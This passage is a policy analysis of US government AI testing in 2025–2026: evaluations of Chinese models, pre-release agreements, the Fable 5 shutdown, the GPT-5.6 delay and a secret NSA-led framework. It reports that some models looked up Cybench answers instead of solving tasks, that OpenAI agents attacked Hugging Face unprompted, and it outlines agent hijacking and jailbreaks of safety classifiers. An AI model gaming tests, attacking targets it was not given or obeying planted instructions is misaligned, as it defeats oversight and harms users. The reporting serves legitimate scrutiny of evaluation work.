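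All five reports compare Chinese models with the best American ones. The May 2026 report has no tests of hijacking, safeguards or political content. None of the five includes a test for discrimination or measures whether DeepSeek's own app protects its users' data.

### How the American models were tested

The center also ran American models on the same ability benchmarks, attacked their agents, tried to jailbreak them and asked them the political questions, so the reports contain a good deal about American models too. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the exploit benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

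In the DeepSeek press release, however, the center named the Chinese model behind each security result but reported the American models only as a group. Readers therefore cannot tell how gpt-oss did, although it would have been the fairest comparison for an open-weight model. The GLM-5.2 report improves on this by naming American models in its tests of hijacking and safeguards.

The set-up in that report also favoured the American models on safeguards. The center tested those models as the public gets them, including any separate filters the developer runs around the model. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, because people who download a model get none. The comparison is realistic about what users get, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model. For the ability tests, the center switched off the American models' filters.

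In the political-narrative test, GPT-5 answered the questions about China as a baseline for the Chinese models. The center has not published a test of whether GPT-5, or any other model, repeats misleading claims by the American government. Such a test would be technically easy because the same method would work with different claims. But someone in the Commerce Department would have to identify the government's misleading claims in writing, and Lutnick seems unlikely to publish such a list.

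While checking the records of its Cybench hacking tests, the center found that some American models had looked up the answers online instead of solving the tasks. NIST reported three cases by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by its o3 and none by DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. The center ran different numbers of attempts for each model, so these counts can't be used to rank them. This finding is the closest the center's published work on these models comes to a behaviour test, and none of the five reports has a section on the subject.

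### The criticisms and the defence

Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, attacked the DeepSeek report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* as "a political hit piece disguised as science". His main complaint was that the center had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to servers in China, and the downloaded weights, which send no data. He stressed that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying.

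Hartford is right about the evidence, and anyone who took the press release as a warning about spyware misread it. But the center tested the downloaded weights on its own machines, as Ticong notes, so the results apply to the version Hartford recommends. Running a model locally doesn't prevent hijacking either, because an agent that obeys instructions planted in an email can still send the owner's passwords to the attacker. The main gap is that the center did not test the app, which is what most casual users have. In its GLM-5.2 report, the center acknowledged that hosted versions might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

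Hartford also objected that the center's reference models left out open models such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral, which he suspected would have done badly too. He overlooked that one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open, though he said elsewhere that it was "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If he is right about that, part of the gap in safeguards is between open and closed models rather than between Chinese and American ones. This is his best point, and the press release doesn't address it.

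The DeepSeek models were also slightly out of date. Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek had released V3.2 the same week. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reported the criticism that DeepSeek had since cut its prices by more than half. A cut of that size would have more than erased GPT-5-mini's 35% advantage if the models used as many tokens as before. Testers can't avoid this problem, but it is a good reason not to base sweeping claims on a cost comparison.

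Hartford's complaint that the center gave no method for its cost figures appears to be wrong, because accounts of the full report in Daily Security Review and iHLS explain how the center paired the models. Both also mention that the center called its findings preliminary. Lutnick was less cautious in the release, where he said that the report was "clear that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He also used the phrase "adversary AI", which the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed to the report itself.

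The center's defence is that outsiders can check much of its work. It named the models and public benchmarks it used, described its settings and published its scores. The Chinese models' weights are free to download, so any university with enough computing power can rerun those tests on them. For V4 and GLM-5.2, the center first reproduced some of the developers' own scores to show that it had set the models up properly. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10% lower. Hartford is right that outsiders can't verify the private benchmarks, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them.

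The center published results that did not suit the administration, which is better evidence of good faith. It reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival, seven months after announcing that DeepSeek's earlier models cost more to use. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. The later publications have plain titles and do not quote a minister. On this evidence, politics affected the choice of subjects and the presentation of the first report more than it affected the measurements.

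The evaluations have supporters in Congress. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cited the DeepSeek evaluation and argued that more such research would strengthen America's "competitive ecosystem" for developers. He praised the work for its value to industry, and Lutnick had presented the center in the same terms from the start.

It is less clear what the government does with the results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, an audit of how far agencies had carried out the White House's recommendations, counted the 2026 evaluations as evidence of a working programme. But the public record did not yet show any agency using the findings to decide what to buy or how to protect critical infrastructure.

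## American agreements to test unreleased models, and their weight in release decisions

The American center needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model, and by May 2026 it had announced agreements with five companies. Its tests have led developers to fix flaws, but have had much less visible effect on whether models are released. The question of whether to release a model arose twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. White House officials and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick handled it both times, and the government published no test results to explain its actions.

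### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The center announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The center later renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The table compares NIST's two announcements, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

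| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with more tests afterwards |
| Stated aims | Assess capabilities and safety risks, and find ways to reduce the risks | Assess national security risks, encourage voluntary product improvements, and inform the government about AI competition between countries |
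| Versions tested | Not stated | Often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Testers | The center, giving feedback together with the British institute | The center, sometimes with staff from other agencies |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Allowed |

Classified testing could cover the weapons knowledge that the center's 2024 biology questions left out, but the public is unlikely to see the results.

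By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not list the evaluations. The joint reports of late 2024 covered two American models, and the reports on Chinese models may account for a few more, but the rest are unknown to the public.

NIST has never published the agreements themselves, so outsiders don't know how long before a release a company must hand over a model, whether it can hold one back, or whether it can stop the center from publishing a result. They also don't know what the renegotiation changed for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department took the May announcement off its website that same month without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

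### Flaws that the testers found

The best evidence that the tests are useful comes from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two governments.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American center found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The center's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a technique they also used on DeepSeek's models, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

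The center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its best-documented success with an American product came from attacking the version already on sale, not from a pre-deployment test. This fits OpenAI's conclusion that continuing work with testers can achieve more than a single examination before launch.

The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, including those for GPT-5, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unusually deep access: prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also exempted the testers' accounts from automatic bans. By the end, the institute thought that the safeguards were substantially stronger, and that anyone developing a general way round them would need sophisticated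 methods and would probably set off enough alerts to get banned first.

Anthropic had American and British government testers try to get past its classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). One jailbreak was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the individual flaw. Anthropic mostly credits "government red-teamers" without saying which country's testers found what.

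The developers wrote these accounts themselves and chose what to include. Neither company mentions a flaw that it knew about and decided not to fix. The center added little of its own. Its statement two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The flaws were very likely real, since a company has little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product, but the claims about how well the fixes worked deserve more caution.

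In 2026 the American center got less credit. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the center found. The center may have found others that the companies left out, but it has published nothing to show this.

All of this testing served to improve products, which both the testers and the company wanted. Nobody had to rule on whether the company could sell the product. A release decision based on a test requires a standard set in advance and an official with the power to apply it. When NIST announced the agreements, it did not describe such a standard or name an official with that power.

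### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic had briefed the center's staff and other officials on the earlier Mythos model before its limited release.

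On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from accessing either new model. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order came after researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged to discuss something else, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express his concern.

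The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said that officials rang at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says that Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and didn't explain the concern in detail either.

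Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Lutnick had justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to deny China the ability that Amazon had demonstrated. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

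But officials had grounds to worry about more than this one demonstration. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with a set of safeguards. Someone who gets past one safeguard might get past others. Anthropic replies that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get one of these requests answered without reaching the model's dangerous abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole range of harmful uses. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and a government testing body would be well placed to check it.

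### The export law

Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power before. The act does not require the President to declare an emergency, so Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties by sending it a letter.

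On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the order. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), says they understood it to be an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had used these notices fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

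The order may not have been lawful. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the act requires before officials identify a technology for control. They also asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had carried them out. They wanted answers by 26 June.

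The security framing mattered in practice because Lutnick could not have used this law against a model that discriminated against job applicants. The change of government explains much less of the decision to impose the restriction. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's AI export rule because the rule burdened companies, but a year later it imposed a restriction of its own. It more likely did so because models had become more capable, although politics may have affected how officials treated Anthropic. The company had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with that dispute.

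### The center's part in the shutdown and the return

According to Transformer, the center was "only peripherally involved". It seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but neither seems to have affected the decision much. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the President, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Lutnick apparently had less influence than his signature suggests. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions, reproduced by Transformer, includes the national cyber director and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but nobody from the center.

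Transformer was arguing for a stronger center, so it had some reason to stress how weak the existing one was. But the timing supports its account. Jassy raised the problem on a Thursday and the order went out on Friday afternoon, which left the center little time to check Amazon's findings, even if someone had asked it to.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, by contrast, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic has said publicly that American officials and the British institute helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but it did not mention an approval. If the government did approve the model, it reversed that judgment within three days because of a private company's research.

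The center played a larger part in restoring access to the models. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reported that the center reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the restrictions.

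If the center's researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the Commerce Department had restricted a model that its own testers considered well protected. But the only public account of their view comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" but keeping the right to change his mind, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, but Axios found it unclear how the company had done so. On 30 June Lutnick removed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He posted that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze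 and approve Fable 5", according to the non-profit Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

The technical work was not the only reason for the change. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The center's tests may have given officials good reason to end the restrictions, but there is no sign that officials imposed them because of the tests.

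### The delay of GPT-5.6

While the order against Anthropic was still in force, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials had acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

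This time officials used no legal power. Trump had signed an order on 2 June telling agencies to set up a voluntary process for testing models before release, but the agencies had not finished designing it. OpenAI agreed to the request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put the number at 20 partners.

It is unclear how much say the government had over which customers got access. Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a looser process, in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.

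OpenAI's own tests gave it no reason to wait for the government. In trials with the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol, the flagship version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend networks.

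On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a wide release of GPT-5.6 (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The center had done further testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Reuters repeated the report in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. OpenAI set the wide release for 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

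This case is better evidence than the other that the center's work affected a release. But it comes from one unnamed source, who did not say what the center found or whether any result would have held the model back. Transformer counts the decision on GPT-5.6 among those in which the center had only a minor role. Both accounts can be true if the center ran the tests and other officials decided what to do about the model.

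A White House official denied that companies need the government's permission to release models. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official pointed out that Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. This seems legally correct, and OpenAI could have refused. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, using a power that no one had expected it to use on a chatbot.

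OpenAI's case also makes it less likely that the Anthropic order was only political punishment, since officials held back a second company's model within two weeks. Politics may still help explain why Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI got a request. A non-political explanation is that Fable 5 was already on sale with a known jailbreak, while OpenAI had shown officials its model before launch.

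### Demands for a regular process

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the United States now had an "informal" licensing system for AI with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Other critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

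In the officials' defence, the models had improved faster than anyone had written rules for them, and a two-week delay is a small harm next to the release of a dangerous model. This defence is stronger for the request to OpenAI than for the order to Anthropic, which also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their networks. Officials can use it only once, because if they expect more such models, they have time to set a standard before the next one.

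Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. Such a scale could give officials the standard they lacked in June, but some of the companies drafting it make the models it would be used to judge.

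Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its staff working alongside the testers. The company presents this as voluntary and as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. But it had a strong incentive to agree, because Lutnick had cited its commitment to work with the government on future releases in the letter that partly lifted his order. Anthropic will also provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, which could make the testers depend for some of their computing power on a company they are testing.

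## The June 2026 executive order and the halt to published findings

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's order led Anthropic to switch off its two new models. The executive order called for the kind of regular testing process that critics of the Anthropic and OpenAI decisions said was missing. But the process covers only hacking, and Trump gave the main decision in it to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. Over the next five months, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments, and they refused to release the rules of the new process.

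### The process step by step

The order was a change of direction for Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. An article on the legal site Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) gave the same explanation a month before the signing.

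The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out these steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House officials and the cybersecurity agency.
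3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it.
5. The developer and the government together select the "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

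The 30 days in step 4 end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves, and no criteria for choosing them. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*.

Step 2 says that the NSA's director sets the threshold, but it doesn't name the official who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both, and Breaking Defense (2026) also describes covered models as those the NSA defines. They are probably right, since Trump gave no other official a final say over the tests.

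Developers can decline to take part. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the order does not oblige a developer to hand over a model before release. Breaking Defense argues that there is nevertheless "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the agency must build its tests whatever the companies do, but this is true only for models already on sale, which the NSA can test anyway.

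The White House went further and denied that it was overseeing AI models at all. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Within two weeks, Lutnick issued his order against Anthropic.

### The risks left out and the center's place

Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside the process. Trump's order has no equivalent process for the other dangers in Biden's 2024 memorandum, such as malicious behaviour by the model itself, or for bias or persuasion.

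The scope was narrow because Mythos's skill at hacking had alarmed officials. The center could also still test for biological risks under its own agreements with developers. But testing capability alone would miss part of what went wrong that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. Only a behaviour test would check whether agents use their hacking ability on targets they weren't given.

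Trump did not mention the center in the order. He mentioned its parent agency, NIST, once, as the body through which the Commerce Secretary is to offer advice on the design of the tests and the voluntary process. The NSA's director has to consult other offices about the threshold, but not NIST. Yet the center already led several of the same agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce.

The White House also published a national security memorandum that week. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal does not report whether Trump withdrew the center's role as the government's main contact with developers, so the omission may be a slight or a real loss of responsibility.

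### The deleted announcement and the June instruction

Public information about the center's work had begun to disappear before the order. Six days after the Commerce Department announced the three new testing agreements in May, visitors to the announcement's page got an error message, and the link then began to redirect to the center's website. Reuters checked the site itself for *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), so the deletion is well established. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained it.

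The Journal reported a month later, citing unnamed people, that White House officials had told the center to remove the announcement while they finished the executive order. This account is plausible because the announcement showed a civilian body making agreements with developers just as officials were deciding to give security agencies a bigger role.

The Journal's sources also said that about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into practice. The center was still testing models and working with other agencies. Asked about the instruction, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it. She said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

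The sources gave different accounts of its purpose. Some officials saw it as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over testing. Some resented him for it because they thought Trump had told a new group to do what the center already did. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve the center's power, and in a policy paper it called for giving the center more resources. OpenAI had worked with the center for two years and had an obvious interest in keeping it, especially if the alternative was an intelligence agency.

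If the Journal's sources were right, the halt was short or had exceptions, because the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, before the deadline for the new framework. The GLM-5.2 assessment even included hacking scores for American models. Perhaps officials exempted Chinese models, or backed down after the press coverage.

The halt had less effect on reports about unreleased American models, because the center had not published a detailed one since late 2024. The instruction mattered more for the future, because it suggested that a civilian body would need permission from security officials to publish its findings.

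### A finished framework that nobody outside could read

The voluntary process needed a written framework, due by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official said on Monday 3 August that it was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Trump had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

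OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. White House staff went through the final version with invited companies the next day, and three unnamed sources said there was no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that, according to people at the companies, officials still planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

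The public knows the framework's contents only through people briefed on those meetings. By their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because a test of an early version may miss abilities that later training adds.

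The framework reportedly leaves out open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. This is a large gap because a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The next day, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering including open models.

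Members of Congress had already questioned Lutnick in June about his order against Anthropic. In August, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told The Daily Signal it was disappointing that the White House had chosen to block the framework's release. She was a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her argument that this oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Trump's order doesn't require any test to be reported to Congress, so members have to ask for information about the tests.

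### The lawsuit over the documents

On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the same order.

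Cairncross's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). No agency had produced a document by 1 September, when the group sued all four. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group stressed that it wanted to know only the rules of the process and who took part, not the classified tests or thresholds. It argued that the information would soon be useless, because each new model passed through a review that nobody outside could see.

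The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October Cairncross's office, answering for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The details below come from *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), in which Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, summarizes the government's letter and its index of the records.

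| Records withheld | Pages | Dates (2026) | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

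The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The exemption covers only properly classified material, but the official had implied that the framework was unclassified, and staff had gone through it with company representatives. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Officials wrote in their letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", a strong claim about seven pages of procedure. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim by early November.

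The government pointed to only one record, the draft order, for the legal basis of the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and it withheld that record too. A programme that only asks companies to cooperate may not need a specific law behind it. But after Lutnick used export controls in June, companies had reason to wonder what officials could do to those that refused.

Even unread, the messages about trusted partners show that officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group and Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government also says that the names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This fits better with OpenAI's account of its own release, in which the company supplied names and the government responded,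 than with the idea that officials drew up the lists themselves.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Officials have said little in public to justify the secrecy. The Daily Signal mentions two defences: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The second is weak because governments often publish drafts.

A better argument for secrecy is that developers could train their models on published tests. The center kept some of its tasks private for this reason when it tested Chinese models. Trump's order adds another danger, because a high score brings a government review and a delay. A developer who knew the tasks and the threshold could avoid both by training a model to score just below it.

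Attackers could also learn from publication. Publishing a test built on real, unrepaired software flaws would reveal those flaws, and a ranking of models by hacking skill would show criminals which one to use. Even the list of trusted partners has some value to a foreign intelligence service, since it shows which organisations a spy could target to steal early access to a powerful model.

But nobody outside the government can find mistakes in the NSA's tests. The British institute published the router error in its Zero Energy test, so readers can allow for it. A similar error by the NSA could lead officials to pass a dangerous model or delay a harmless one, and neither the public nor a competing developer would hear of it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to find out what the evaluations conclude, and warns that the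 secrecy will undermine public trust at home and abroad.

Secret rules cause other problems too. Semafor reported worries in the industry that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about, which a voluntary system depends on them to do. Customers also have no published criteria for becoming trusted partners, and a business that gets early access to a model like Mythos can repair its software before its competitors do.

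Critics came from opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work", as Nolan reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about burdens on industry, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

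Protect Democracy compared the government with the companies it was supposed to check. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, while independent researchers working on that problem could not tell whether the government's reviews would look for it. The comparison is a little unfair, since an account of a past incident gives away less than details of a test still in use would. But it does show that a company can publish a lot about a dangerous failure when it wants to.

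Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The arguments for secrecy are strong for test tasks and fairly strong for the threshold. They are weaker for overall results, which the British institute regularly publishes, and very weak for the rules on confidentiality, timing and eligibility that the framework is supposed to contain.

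### Outside assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, proposed a way to keep the tests secret and still have someone check them. She mainly objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

She wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These non-profit organisations do long-term research for the government and already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services.

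In the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital or a bank could see whether it qualified, and an unsuccessful applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal. Publishing them would pose almost no security risk, because they would reveal neither the tests nor the results.

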